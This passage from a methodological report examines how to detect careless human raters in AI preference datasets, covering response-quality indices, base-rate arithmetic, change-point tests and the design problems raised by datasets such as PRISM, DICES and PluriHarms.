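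The figures for Mahalanobis distance and the person-total correlation are also somewhat inflated, because Goldammer and colleagues knew who had answered carefully and could use those people to set the norm, which a dataset builder can't do.

### Partial carelessness, wording and layout

Average time per item detected people who were careless throughout about as well as the best indices, but it was much weaker when people were careless only in the last third, because the average also included their careful responses. Even–odd consistency and the synonym index lost less accuracy, and neither index's accuracy differed reliably between the two conditions in statistical tests.

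Among the conscripts, lz detected partial carelessness better than full carelessness, possibly because someone who is careless throughout also distorts the trait estimate that lz uses to predict their answers. But among the online workers, lz detected full carelessness better. Goldammer and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

Without reversed items, the accuracy of longstring and IRV fell to chance level, even for people who had been careless throughout. This drop is only suggestive, because no index changed significantly between the two conscript experiments after correction for the number of comparisons, but it fits the earlier argument about ratings of single answers.

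Goldammer and colleagues also set out to learn whether showing one item per page or several in a grid affects detection, but they report no such comparison and list layout among the questions for future studies. Layout matters for preference tasks too, since annotators make a single choice on some pages and fill in a grid of ratings on others.

### Indices against planted items

Goldammer and colleagues encourage researchers to use indirect indices instead of planted items, but in their results, whether this is good advice depends on the planted items. The conscripts saw only three absurd statements, and most indices detected carelessness at least as well as those statements did. In the first experiment with online workers, eight absurd statements beat or matched every individual index, with an AUC of 0.98 for people who were careless throughout. The other online experiment used eight instructions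 to pick a given option, which did less well, with an AUC of 0.84.

Eight checks among 60 ordinary items is a lot, though Community Alignment's training phase had nearly as high a share. Even so, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of careful answers, the eight checks, which were absurd statements, caught only 17% of people who had been careless for the last third of the items, compared with 85% of those who had been careless throughout. With the checks in random positions, someone who stopped paying attention that late would meet only two or three of them afterwards.

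Combining indices improved detection. In the first conscript experiment, even–odd consistency caught 53% of partly careless people at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of careful ones. A statistical model that weighted all 12 effective indices caught 69%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gain was larger, from 14% to 46%.

Some of the results for combined indices look too good. In the first experiment with online workers, the combination detected every partly careless person at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the second, which used the same questionnaire and instructions, it detected only 38%. The only difference between the combinations was that the first included three more person-fit statistics, one of which was lz, and none of the three had an AUC above 0.59 on its own in that experiment. For people who were careless throughout, the combinations in both experiments included the three statistics,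 and detection was again perfect.

It seems unlikely that combining three weak indices detected carelessness perfectly. The combination may instead have picked up some other difference between the first and second time people filled in the questionnaire. Goldammer and colleagues note that the accuracy of these statistics may depend on whether the careful answers come from the same people or from others. They also describe no test of the fitted combinations on new respondents, which would show how much of the gain came from fitting noise. The figures from the conscripts are therefore a safer guide, though they too may somewhat overstate accuracy.

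### When people choose instead of rating

The nearest test to preference choices comes from questionnaires in which people rank statements. Kupffer (2025), in *Development and Validation of Indices for Detecting Careless Responding*, adapted the indices to triplets, which are sets of three statements that people rank from most to least like themselves. Each ranking amounts to three choices between two statements, much like three preference pairs. The adapted indices include:

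- The number of times in a row that a person repeats the same order, such as 2-1-3.
- The share of triplets that a person leaves in the order shown on the screen.
- The variety of orders. With h_k as the share of triplets given order k, this is −Σ h_k ln(h_k) / ln 6. It is 1 for someone who uses all six orders equally often and 0 for someone who always uses the same one.
- Consistency with a fitted model. The model estimates a person's traits from all their rankings, and the score is the share of two-way choices for which it gave the chosen statement a probability above 50%.

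For preference pairs, the variety index would divide by ln 2 instead of ln 6 and, like IRV, would depend only on the share of left clicks. The model-based score has a closer counterpart in a model of a rater's own tastes, such as the one used to calculate root likelihood.

Kupffer tested the indices in a laboratory study of 430 people who each ranked 84 triplets. A control group of 140 answered normally. Kupffer told another 140 to answer like someone who was only there for the payment or course credit, and kept the 116 of them who could recall these instructions in the analysis.

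The table shows the averages for the two groups. Cohen's d is the difference between them in standard deviations. The next column gives the AUC that d implies if scores are normally distributed, which is only a rough guide because several of them aren't. The last column comes from Kupffer's simulation, in which the share of careless respondents ranged from 2% to 37%.

| Index | Control | Told to be careless | d | Rough AUC in people | AUC in simulation |
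|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share left in the displayed order | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Variety of orders | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Consistency with the model | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Most repeats in a row | 2.29 | 6.13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 10.5 | 18.8 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to identify individuals reliably. Total completion time did not differ between the groups. The careless group failed an average of only 0.38 of the two planted checks, which were triplets that told them which order to choose, so most people who were trying to be careless still passed both.

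A third group of 150 worked among planned distractions, such as a ringing phone and pop-up advertisements. These are probably more like what makes paid raters lose concentration than an instruction to be careless is. None of the indices computed from the rankings differed clearly between this group and the control group. But 70% of the group reported no disturbance and were excluded from the analysis. With only 45 people left, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

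Mahalanobis distance also detected carelessness much less accurately than it had on ordinary questionnaires. Choices between two options may provide too little information for it. The calculation may also have been unstable, because the average distance in Kupffer's simulation was negative when 37% of respondents were careless, and a properly computed distance can't be negative. Kupffer recommends using it only as an additional measure, if at all.

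Neither Kupffer nor Goldammer and colleagues tested people who judge chatbot answers. Kupffer's participants all ranked the same short statements about themselves, whereas raters read long answers on unrelated subjects. A dataset builder could run the same kind of experiment by asking a randomly chosen group of raters to put no effort into judging one batch of pairs. The experiment would not need to be large, since Goldammer and colleagues measured AUCs with a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 using groups of about 120.

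### Why simulated carelessness is easier to detect

In Kupffer's simulation, the model-based consistency score had an AUC of at least 0.91, compared with roughly 0.64 among real people. One reason is that the simulated careful respondents followed the same kind of model that the score is based on, and real people fit that model less well. This reason also applied to the simulated conjoint surveys.

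The simulated careless respondents also ignored the statements completely. They either chose orders at random or repeated one order, for five triplets at a time or for the whole questionnaire. Kupffer interviewed the people in the laboratory and found that real carelessness was less complete. In the group told to be careless, only 11% said they had not read the statements, while 31% said they had skimmed them and 21% said they had read them all. Answers from someone who skims still partly reflect what that person thinks, so they look more like careful answers.

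The main exception was the index for copying the displayed order, which separated careless from careful people about as well in the real data as in the simulation. This is probably because 41% of the careless group said they had copied the order, while the simulation made that order only slightly more likely than the others.

Other researchers have found the same gap. Goldammer and colleagues cite an experiment by Niessen and colleagues in which detection rates were markedly lower for human carelessness than for computer-generated random answers. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* tested a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The method beat the traditional indices on simulated data but not on answers from people told to be careless.

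The coin-flipping raters in the earlier calculations are idealized in the same way, so detection rates for them are best read as upper limits for raters who skim.

### When indicators agree with each other

Most researchers have no group of known careless respondents, so they often check whether people who look careless on one indicator also look careless on others. Ertuna and colleagues did this with 1,112 Turkish university students who filled in 65 items on paper. One item, about 40% of the way through, was an instruction to tick "Neutral", and 126 students ticked something else.

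These 126 students had an average longest run of 15.15, compared with 9.27 for the rest (d = 1.16). Their even–odd scores, where a higher number means more inconsistency, were also higher, at 1.10 compared with 0.55 (d = 1.06). Ertuna and colleagues take this agreement as support for using the instructed item to classify students as careless.

These differences are much larger than those Kupffer found, but the comparison groups students by whether they failed an instructed item, which is an imperfect measure of carelessness. Of the 126 students who failed it, 122 ticked "Agree" or "Strongly agree". Someone who ticks "Agree" all the way down the page fails the instructed item, produces a long run and contradicts themselves on the reversed items. All three indicators respond to the same habit, so their agreement is weak evidence that they detect other kinds of carelessness. A student who ticked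 "Neutral" all the way down would pass the instructed item and be counted as attentive, as would about one in five of those who ticked at random.

An index can also miss most careless respondents even when their average score differs greatly from that of careful ones. In a supplementary analysis, Ertuna and colleagues flagged longest runs of 20.72 or more and even–odd scores of 1.707 or more. On average, students who failed the instructed item were well below both cut-offs.

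Kupffer's third study also examined agreement, between formats. In it, 1,513 people answered questionnaires with both ratings and rankings, and all but one of the adapted indices correlated with their counterparts as expected. This makes it more likely that the two versions measure the same behavior, but it cannot show that the behavior is carelessness.

### Finding careless groups and the moment attention lapses

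A mixture model describes the sample as a few hidden groups, each with its own typical scores on the indices. Fitting the model requires no known examples of carelessness and gives an estimate of how likely each person is to belong to each group. Kupffer applied one type, latent profile analysis, to an online sample of 1,169 people.

A model with two groups put 16% of the sample in the careless-looking group, while a model with four groups put 24% in three such groups. Members of one, with 2% of the sample, repeated the same order about 21 times in a row, and members of another, with 3%, skipped 69% of the items. The largest, with 19%, differed less from the careful group, but its members failed an average of 0.57 out of two planted checks, compared with 0.01 in the careful group. The model had not used those checks, so they are useful evidence that the grouping reflects attention. They don't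 show how many of the 19% were careless, and the total share placed in careless-looking groups depends on how many groups the analyst allows.

Other methods, called change-point methods, are meant to detect when a person stops paying attention. Goldammer and colleagues did not test them, but note that they let researchers keep the answers from before the change and treat only the later ones as missing. This suits preference data, where discarding all of a rater's labels may mean losing hundreds of good ones.

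Suppose a rater judges 200 clear pairs, and attentive raters pick the majority's answer 90% of the time. This rater does the same for the first 180 pairs and then flips a coin for the last 20. Their overall agreement with the majority falls only to about 86%. A cut-off on overall agreement that wrongly flags 1% of attentive raters would catch this rater about 29% of the time. A change-point test works as follows:

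1. Give each choice a score that shows how much better coin-flipping explains it than attention does. An agreement with the majority scores ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and a disagreement scores ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61.
2. For every possible starting point, add up the scores from there to the last task.
3. Find the largest total. If it is above ln(100), or 4.6, flag the rater from that starting point onwards.

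An attentive rater exceeds this threshold at most 1% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin for the last 20 tasks exceeds it at least 87% of the time. A lapse of five tasks would usually go unnoticed because it adds only about 2.6 to the score on average. This version also assumes that the rater never recovers and that all attentive raters agree with the majority equally often. A rater with unusual tastes would disagree from the start, so estimating the expected agreement rate from that rater's own early choices would be fairer.

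### Cut-offs and base rates

Every index requires a cut-off, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Sensitivity is the share of careless raters that the cut-off flags, and specificity is the share of careful raters that it does not flag. The share of flagged raters who are careless depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is the share of careless raters in the pool.

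Suppose 100 raters in a pool of 1,000 are careless. An index with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 80 of them, along with 5% of the 900 careful raters, or 45 people. Only 64% of the 125 flagged raters are therefore careless. The table shows other cases, including the detection rates for partial carelessness from the first conscript experiment.

| Method | Careless raters flagged, out of 100 | Careful raters flagged, out of 900 | Share of flagged raters who are careless |
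|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Even–odd consistency, 95% specificity | 53 | 45 | 54% |
| Even–odd consistency, 99% specificity | 14 | 9 | 61% |
| All effective indices combined, 99% specificity | 46 | 9 | 84% |

A builder who removed everyone flagged by an index with 90% specificity would therefore lose more careful raters than careless ones. This is easy to overlook in the experiments because about half of the answers in each comparison were careless. At that base rate, 94% of the flags from an index with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct.

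The calculation also works in reverse. If a share F of all raters is flagged, the base rate is

(F − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an index with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12.5% of raters, this implies that 10% of raters are careless. If the specificity is 90% instead, the same share of flags implies that only 3.6% are. The share of flagged raters is therefore a poor estimate of how common carelessness is, unless someone has measured the index's error rates on similar raters doing similar tasks.

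### Requiring two flags

Analysts can reduce false alarms by flagging only raters who fail two indices. If each index has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent, both flag 64% of careless raters and only 0.25% of careful ones. But errors are often correlated. If the two flags have a correlation ρ within each group, both indices flag a share s² + ρs(1 − s) of the group, where s is the share that each flags alone. For the same pool of 1,000 raters, this gives:

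| Rule | Careless raters flagged, out of 100 | Careful raters flagged, out of 900 | Share of flagged raters who are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Both indices, ρ = 0 | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Both indices, ρ = 0.3 | 69 | 15 | 82% |
| Both indices, ρ = 0.9 | 78 | 41 | 66% |

In Kupffer's online sample, the longest and average runs of repeated orders had a correlation of 0.93, so failing both indices is little more evidence of carelessness than failing one. The longest run and the model-based consistency score had a correlation of only 0.01.

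However, two indices may be nearly uncorrelated because they detect different people, such as straight-liners and random clickers. A rule that requires both flags would then miss most of each group. In Kupffer's sample, 24% of people failed at least one of 11 indicators, but only 10% failed two or more.

The correlation between indices among careful raters matters most for false alarms, but an analyst can't calculate it without knowing which raters are careful. A careful rater with minority tastes can have both a large Mahalanobis distance and a low reliability score, because both compare the rater with the majority. Flags from these two indices together should count for much less than a long run of left clicks combined with poor agreement on repeated pairs.

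## When raters see different items

Participants in the experiments on careless responding all answered the same items, but raters in most preference datasets see different ones. Many of the indices therefore depend on which items a rater saw as well as on how carefully the rater read them.

### What goes into a rating

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 100. The score that rater i gives to item j has four parts:

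x_ij = a_i + q_j + t_ij + e_ij

- a_i is the rater's mean, which is high for generous raters and low for strict ones.
- q_j is the quality of the item, or how far people in general score it above or below average.
- t_ij is the rater's own taste for that item.
- e_ij is error, meaning whatever would change if the same rater scored the same item again. Lapses of attention belong here.

IRV is the standard deviation of one rater's scores, so the rater's mean has no effect on it. If the other three parts vary independently, their variances add up:

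IRV² = (item SD)² + (taste SD)² + (error SD)²

Raters who see different items can differ in IRV because of the items alone. If they all rated the same items, the item SD would be the same for everyone, and any difference in IRV would have to come from taste or error.

Suppose two equally careful raters, Ana and Ben, both have an error SD of 10 and no unusual tastes. Ana's items are similar in quality, with an SD of 10, so her IRV is √(100 + 100), or about 14. Ben's items have an SD of 25, so his IRV is √(625 + 100), or about 27. Careless raters can produce similar values. Someone who sets the slider at random between 25 and 75 has an IRV of about 14, and someone who uses the whole scale at random has an IRV of about 29. Rules that flag low or high IRVs would therefore catch Ana for her low value and Ben for his high one.

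Using a different index may only change which rater looks more careful. The person-total correlation, which compares a rater's scores with the items' average scores, is 10/14 (0.71) for Ana and 25/27 (0.93) for Ben. Ben now looks more careful, again only because of his items.

Giving everyone the same items makes IRV fairer but not necessarily more sensitive. If all raters had Ben's items, doubling a rater's error SD from 10 to 20 would raise IRV only from 27 to 32.

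### Which indices still work

The table shows what happens to each index when raters see different items.

| Index | Effect of different items |
|---|---|
| Longstring and Laz.R on shuffled sides | Almost none, because the shuffling works the same way for everyone |
| Exact repeats | None for ratings; for choices, agreement is lower on close pairs |
| Longstring on ratings of single answers | Runs are longer for raters who see answers of similar quality |
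| IRV of ratings | Higher for raters who see more varied items |
| Near-duplicate items | Real differences between the items look like inconsistency |
| Root likelihood | Lower for raters who see close pairs |
| Person-total correlation, reliability scores | Require several raters per item, and are lower for raters who see close pairs |
| Psychometric synonyms, Mahalanobis distance | Require many raters who judged the same items |

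Exact repeats work because the rater's mean, the item's quality and the rater's taste are the same both times, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only error. The SD of these differences is √2 times the error SD, or about 14 for both Ana and Ben. With near-duplicates, the quality and taste terms don't fully cancel.

When raters choose between two responses, how often they repeat their choice also depends on how close the responses are in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with independent choices, a rater agrees with their earlier choice 79% of the time at a reward gap of 2 and 53% at a gap of 0.5. To compare raters on repeats, a builder should therefore repeat the same pairs for everyone, or at least pairs that are equally easy to judge.

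The indices in the last row of the table need raters who have judged the same two items, and having several raters per item does not guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge 50 items drawn at random from a pool of 10,000. Each item receives five judgements on average, but the chance that a particular rater saw both of any two items is (50/10,000)², or 1 in 40,000. Only about one in 40 combinations of two items has a rater in common, which is too little overlap to compute correlations between items.

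### PRISM, where raters write their own prompts

PRISM is a particularly hard case because no two participants had the same conversation. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each of them to have six conversations with chatbots. Each conversation worked as follows:

1. The participant chose one of three types of conversation (about anything, about their values, or about something controversial) and wrote an opening prompt. They were to have two conversations of each type.
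2. Up to four of 21 models answered. The participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it.
3. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. At each later turn it wrote two answers, and the participant scored both.

The result is 68,371 scored answers, or about 46 per participant. That would be enough to compute an IRV for most participants, but the design makes the items vary more for some than for others. Kirk and colleagues found that scores differed less in later turns, where both answers came from one model and were more alike. Participants who held longer conversations therefore scored a larger share of similar answers.

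For example, suppose the item SD is 25 among opening answers and 10 among later ones, with the same average quality in both. Two equally careful participants each have six conversations and an error SD of 10. One stops after two turns every time, which gives 24 opening scores, 12 later ones, and an IRV of about 23. The other continues for six turns every time, which gives 24 opening scores, 60 later ones, and an IRV of about 19. Their IRVs differ only because the second participant had longer conversations.

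The items may also depend on the participant's effort. Someone in a hurry might type "Tell me a joke" six times and get six sets of similar answers. Their low IRV would then reflect items that were similar because of their own lack of effort, and correcting IRV for item quality would remove part of the evidence of that lack of effort.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings, and that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores because using it takes more thought. One advantage of the hidden number is that a careful participant is unlikely to stop the slider at exactly 63 five times in a row, though they may well give several answers the top score of 100. If the page allowed participants to leave the slider where it started, a run of 63s would suggest that they had done so.

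### DICES-350, where everyone rated everything

By contrast, in the DICES-350 part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 raters in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe".

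The researchers removed 19 raters (15%) for low-quality work, which left 104. Low-quality work included spending suspiciously little time on the task and giving every conversation the same label. To check speed, they counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the 120-second median time.

Both checks are more convincing because the raters saw the same conversations, so shorter conversations can't explain why one rater was faster than another. Experts rated about a fifth of the 350 conversations as extremely harmful, so anyone who labeled all of them "safe" gave that label to about 70 of the extremely harmful ones. Such a rater might be extremely permissive, but can't have received a safer set of conversations than the other raters.

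The synonym index would also work here. With 104 raters, the correlation between two unrelated conversations typically differs from zero by only about 0.1, so few pairs would pass the usual threshold of 0.60 by chance. The full Mahalanobis distance would still fail because it requires more raters than items. An analyst would first have to combine the 350 conversations into fewer scores, such as one per topic.

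In another part of the dataset, DICES-990, each of 173 raters judged only some of the 990 conversations, about 417 on average. If the assignment was random, any two conversations had about 31 raters in common. These indices therefore don't require every rater to judge every item, although few dataset builders can afford this much overlap.

### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues propose an index for datasets without repeated items. They apply it to the harm ratings in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The calculation has four steps:

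1. Three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. A theme label counts only if all three models agree on it.
2. For each rater, and each theme in which that rater has scored at least five prompts, compute the variance of the scores.
3. Draw many random sets of the same size from all of that rater's scores, and average their variances.
4. Divide the variance within the theme by this average.

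A ratio well below 1 means that the rater's scores vary less within the theme than in random sets. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stable preferences, a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well above 1 as pronounced instability.

Dividing by the rater's own baseline is meant to make the index comparable across raters and themes, regardless of which part of the scale a rater uses or how noisy their scores are overall. It does correct for scale use. If one rater keeps all scores between 40 and 60 and another spreads the same pattern over the whole scale, both get the same ratio. The minimum of five prompts keeps very small themes from producing extreme values. Both precautions are sensible, but the index still counts every difference within a theme as inconsistency, including differences between mild and severe prompts.

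The next table applies the index to three imaginary raters, who each score five prompts on privacy, five on fraud and five on self-harm. The top row gives each prompt's severity, measured as its average score from a large group. The random scores are the digits of pi taken two at a time. The last column gives the correlation between each rater's scores and the severities.

| Rater | Privacy | Fraud | Self-harm | Average ratio | Correlation with severity |
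|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Severity of the prompts) | 5 20 40 60 75 | 15 30 50 70 85 | 25 40 60 80 95 | | |
| Scores by theme only | 20 20 20 20 20 | 50 50 50 50 50 | 80 80 80 80 80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tracks severity exactly | 5 20 40 60 75 | 15 30 50 70 85 | 25 40 60 80 95 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Answers at random | 31 41 59 26 53 | 58 97 93 23 84 | 62 64 33 83 27 | 0.89 | −0.04 |

The rater who tracks severity exactly has a slightly higher ratio than the one who answers at random. The rater with the best ratio reads only far enough to recognize the topic and gives every prompt on that topic the same score.

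On average, a random set of a rater's scores has the same variance as all of that rater's scores. The ratio therefore compares the variation within a theme with the rater's total variation. It measures how much of the variation in a rater's scores the theme labels fail to explain, which is different from how much is due to error.

This is a serious problem in *PluriHarms* because its prompts differ in severity by design. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from entirely benign to clearly harmful, then selected 150 prompts from across this range, with no more than two from any one starting prompt. A careful rater should give different scores to different prompts on the same theme.

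Ghafouri and colleagues' statistics suggest that the ratio depends more on the prompts than on the raters. Their model attributes about 51% of the variation in the ratio to differences between themes and 11% to differences between raters, with 37% left unexplained. They conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait of individuals, but the same result would be expected if some themes contain a wider range of severity than others.

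The ratio does contain some information about error. In PluriHarms, everyone rated the same prompts, so a noisier rater should have a somewhat higher ratio than a less noisy one with the same tastes, but the effect may be small. Suppose all raters get Ben's items, which have a total variance of 625 and a within-theme variance of 525. An error SD of 10 then gives a ratio of (525 + 100)/(625 + 100), or 0.86. Raising the error SD to 25 increases the ratio only to 0.92.

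If raters see different items, the differences between those items can change the ratio enough to hide this weak signal. A rater with the same total item variance and the same error SD of 10, but with only 100 of that variance within themes, gets a ratio of 0.28 instead of 0.86.

Ghafouri and colleagues also apply the ratio to PRISM, where the design adds another problem because even careful participants could get a low ratio. A participant sent only about 18 messages, so five on the same theme would often come from one or two conversations. After the first turn of a conversation, all the answers came from a single model and received similar scores.

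PluriHarms has 100 ratings per prompt, so an analyst can use a better index, the person-total correlation. The last column of the table shows that it separates the severity tracker from the random scorer. It also penalizes unusual tastes, but it does not score raters who attend to severity as if they had no preferences. The choice of index matters because Ghafouri and colleagues use the ratio to test what happens when a builder removes the most inconsistent raters.

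### Too few labels per rater

Even a well-chosen index gives extreme values when a rater has few labels. In the random row of the table, the ratios for the three themes were 0.31, 1.50 and 0.86, although the same process produced all the scores.

The raters with the worst scores are often the ones with the least data. Suppose every rater in a pool matches the true label 65% of the time. A rater with 10 labels has a 9% chance of a measured accuracy of 40% or less. For a rater with 100 labels, the chance is below one in a million. This probably explains the very low reliability scores in MultiPref, most of which belonged to raters with few labels.

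A common remedy is to pull each score towards the average, more strongly when the rater has fewer labels. If true accuracies have an SD of 10 percentage points around 65%, the best estimate is roughly the rater's score after adding 22 imaginary labels of average accuracy. A rater who matched on 4 of 10 labels then scores 57%, and one who matched on 40 of 100 scores 45%, so the second is now rightly the more suspect. This protects new raters from removal on thin evidence, but a careless newcomer will also look nearly average for a while.

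However, more labels do not correct for unequal items. Huang and colleagues' model has no term for difficulty, so their claim that the scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, and do not unfairly penalize raters who judged many ambiguous pairs, seems too optimistic. Suppose three raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, choose between two labels for each pair. On a clear pair, all three agree, and each gets credit for 0.98 of a correct answer. On a close pair, they split two to one. The two in the majority get 0.8 each and the other gets 0.2, an average of 0.6. A rater whose pairs were mostly close would get a lower score than an equally careful rater with clear pairs.

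### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct solution is to have every rater rate every item, as in DICES-350, but this takes much more work per item. The 123 raters produced 43,050 ratings of whole conversations but covered only 350 conversations. With the three to five raters per conversation that Aroyo and colleagues describe as typical, the same number of ratings would have covered between 8,610 and 14,350 conversations. At the median pace, each rater would need nearly 12 hours to rate all 350.

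Anchor items are a cheaper version of the same idea. Every rater gets the same small set of items, scattered among their other tasks, and the analyst compares raters only on that set. If 1,000 raters do 50 tasks each and 10 of these are anchors, the anchors use 20% of the labels and produce 1,000 judgements of each anchor item, far more than training needs. The comparison is still rough, because an SD estimated from 10 scores has a standard error of about 24%. The anchors should appear throughout the session, since attention varies, and they should include both clear and close cases. If some raters work for months, the builder has to replace the anchors before those raters recognize them.

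The builder can also divide the items into blocks and give several raters the same block. Suppose 1,000 raters each do 50 tasks from a pool of 500 items, so that every item gets 100 ratings. If the builder scatters the items at random, any two have only about 10 raters in common. If the builder makes 20 blocks of 25 items and gives each rater two blocks, any two items in the same block have 100 raters in common. If one group of raters gets blocks 1 and 2, the next group gets blocks 2 and 3, and so on, the shared blocks allow comparisons across the whole pool.

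Blocks require no extra labels when the builder already wants many ratings per item. But they don't increase the number of raters per item, so if each item gets five ratings, two items in the same block share only five raters, which is too few for the synonym index. Item variance is the same for all five raters, so their IRVs are comparable.

Random assignment takes little effort and gives all raters the same item variance on average, with only chance differences remaining. If the whole pool has an item SD of 20 and each rater gets 50 items, the item SD for a typical rater will be between about 18 and 22. With an error SD of 10, that gives IRVs between 21 and 24, a much smaller gap than the one between Ana and Ben. Random assignment isn't possible when raters write their own prompts. When items require a particular language or expertise, a builder can randomize within each group of qualified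 raters and compare raters only within the same group.

For existing data, analysts can estimate the quality of each item and subtract it. The residual is the rater's score minus the rater's mean and the estimated quality:

residual = x_ij − a_i − (estimated q_j)

If the estimates were perfect, Ana and Ben would both have a residual SD of 10. If the estimates capture only 70% of the item variance, Ana's residual SD is √(30 + 100), or about 11, and Ben's is √(187.5 + 100), or about 17. The correction helps, but Ben still looks much less careful than Ana.

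Even 70% may be hard to reach without other people's ratings of the same item. In PluriHarms, the severity that the language model was asked to produce correlated at only 0.59 with people's ratings. A statistical model using 42 prompt features explained 27% of the variation in individual scores, although part of the rest was taste and error, which no measure of quality could explain. For PRISM, an analyst could use a reward model to estimate the quality of each answer. That model should not have been trained on the same rater's scores, since it might have learned to reproduce them. If the reward model favors long answers, raters who prefer short ones will have large residuals. The residual always includes taste, so a large one is not by itself a sign of error.

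### Users who bring their own questions

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from ordinary users. OpenAI occasionally shows a ChatGPT user two answers to their question and asks which is better. The company can't choose the prompts or ask for the same comparison twice, which rules out anchor items, random assignment and planned repeats.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one of which is usually better. Attentive users should then choose the better model more often than careless ones do. Let μ (mu) be the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer model A, and let η again be the share of comparisons that a user attends to. Then:

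P(the user picks model A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks model A 74% of the time, a user who attends to half the comparisons does so 62% of the time, and a user who chooses at random does so 50% of the time. Solving the formula for η gives an estimate of 0.12/0.24, or 0.5, for a user who picks model A in 62% of comparisons. The calculation doesn't use the prompts or the text of the answers.

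Cai and Li estimate η for all users together. Like Dawid and Skene's method, their method alternates between two steps. One estimates each user's attentiveness, and the other estimates how attentiveness varies across the population.

The choices alone cannot determine both μ and η. If everyone picks model A 60% of the time, all users may be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or they may all have an η of 0.2 with a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore recommend measuring μ separately, by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. With only 30 labels, the standard error of μ would be about 0.08, so the user who picks model A 62% of the time could have an η anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. An error in μ barely affects the order of users, so it matters less if the company only wants to rank them.

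Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. They used a reward model to generate attentive choices and coin flips to generate careless ones. They trained a chatbot on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat its untrained version, for three pairs of answering models. The second column is calculated from the formula, and the last shows what filtering could achieve if the company knew each user's true attentiveness.

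| μ | Standard error of η for a coin flipper | No filtering | Filtering by estimated η | Filtering by true η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.15 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 0.29 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | Cannot be estimated | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both answers came from the same model, filtering had no effect, because attentive and careless users both pick each side half the time. A very large gap between the models makes careless users easier to identify, but Cai and Li note that it can make the data less useful for training, because the worse answers are too weak for the chatbot to learn much from them.

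The test used only simulated users, who fitted the method's assumptions. They all judged answers by the same standard and received random selections of prompts. Real users ask about different subjects. Suppose model A wins 74% of comparisons overall but only 55% in creative writing. A fully attentive user who only asks for poems would have an estimated η of 0.05/0.24, or about 0.2. Cai and Li recognize this problem and suggest estimating a separate μ for each group of similar prompts, which would require more data from every user.

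The method also assumes that a careful user shares the general preference for model A. Someone who reliably prefers model B's style will appear careless. If model A usually writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will appear extremely attentive.

The same idea could apply to PRISM, since the dataset records which model wrote each answer. But PRISM asked each participant for only six opening prompts, and only those turns compare different models. With six choices and a μ of 0.74, the standard error of η for someone who chooses at random would be about 0.85, which is nearly as large as the difference in η between someone who reads nothing and someone who reads everything.

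## When raters are paid per task

The indices summarize each rater with a single figure, such as a retest agreement of 82% or an estimated η of 0.5. This makes sense if a rater's attention is fairly stable. But under a piece rate (pay per completed task), attention becomes a choice the rater makes for each item. Suppose a company pays 50 cents per preference pair. A rater who spends two minutes reading both answers earns $15 an hour, while one who glances at them for 30 seconds earns $60.

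A rater paid per task may read short pairs carefully and guess on long ones. At 50 cents a pair, careful reading pays $30 an hour on pairs that take one minute and $7.50 on pairs that take four. Suppose this rater changes their mind on one in ten of the pairs they read carefully. When pairs are shown again, they will match their earlier choice on about 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. If half of all pairs are long, their overall agreement rate is 70%, but a sample of 20 repeated pairs would give an expected rate of 80% if 15 of them were short. A dataset builder can check agreement separately for short and long pairs, although long pairs may also be harder for raters who do read them.

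### Whether pay changes how carefully people work

Early evidence suggested that pay had little effect on quality. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, completed more tasks when pay per task was higher but did not do them any better. They attributed this to workers basing their idea of fair pay on whatever the job offers, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021).

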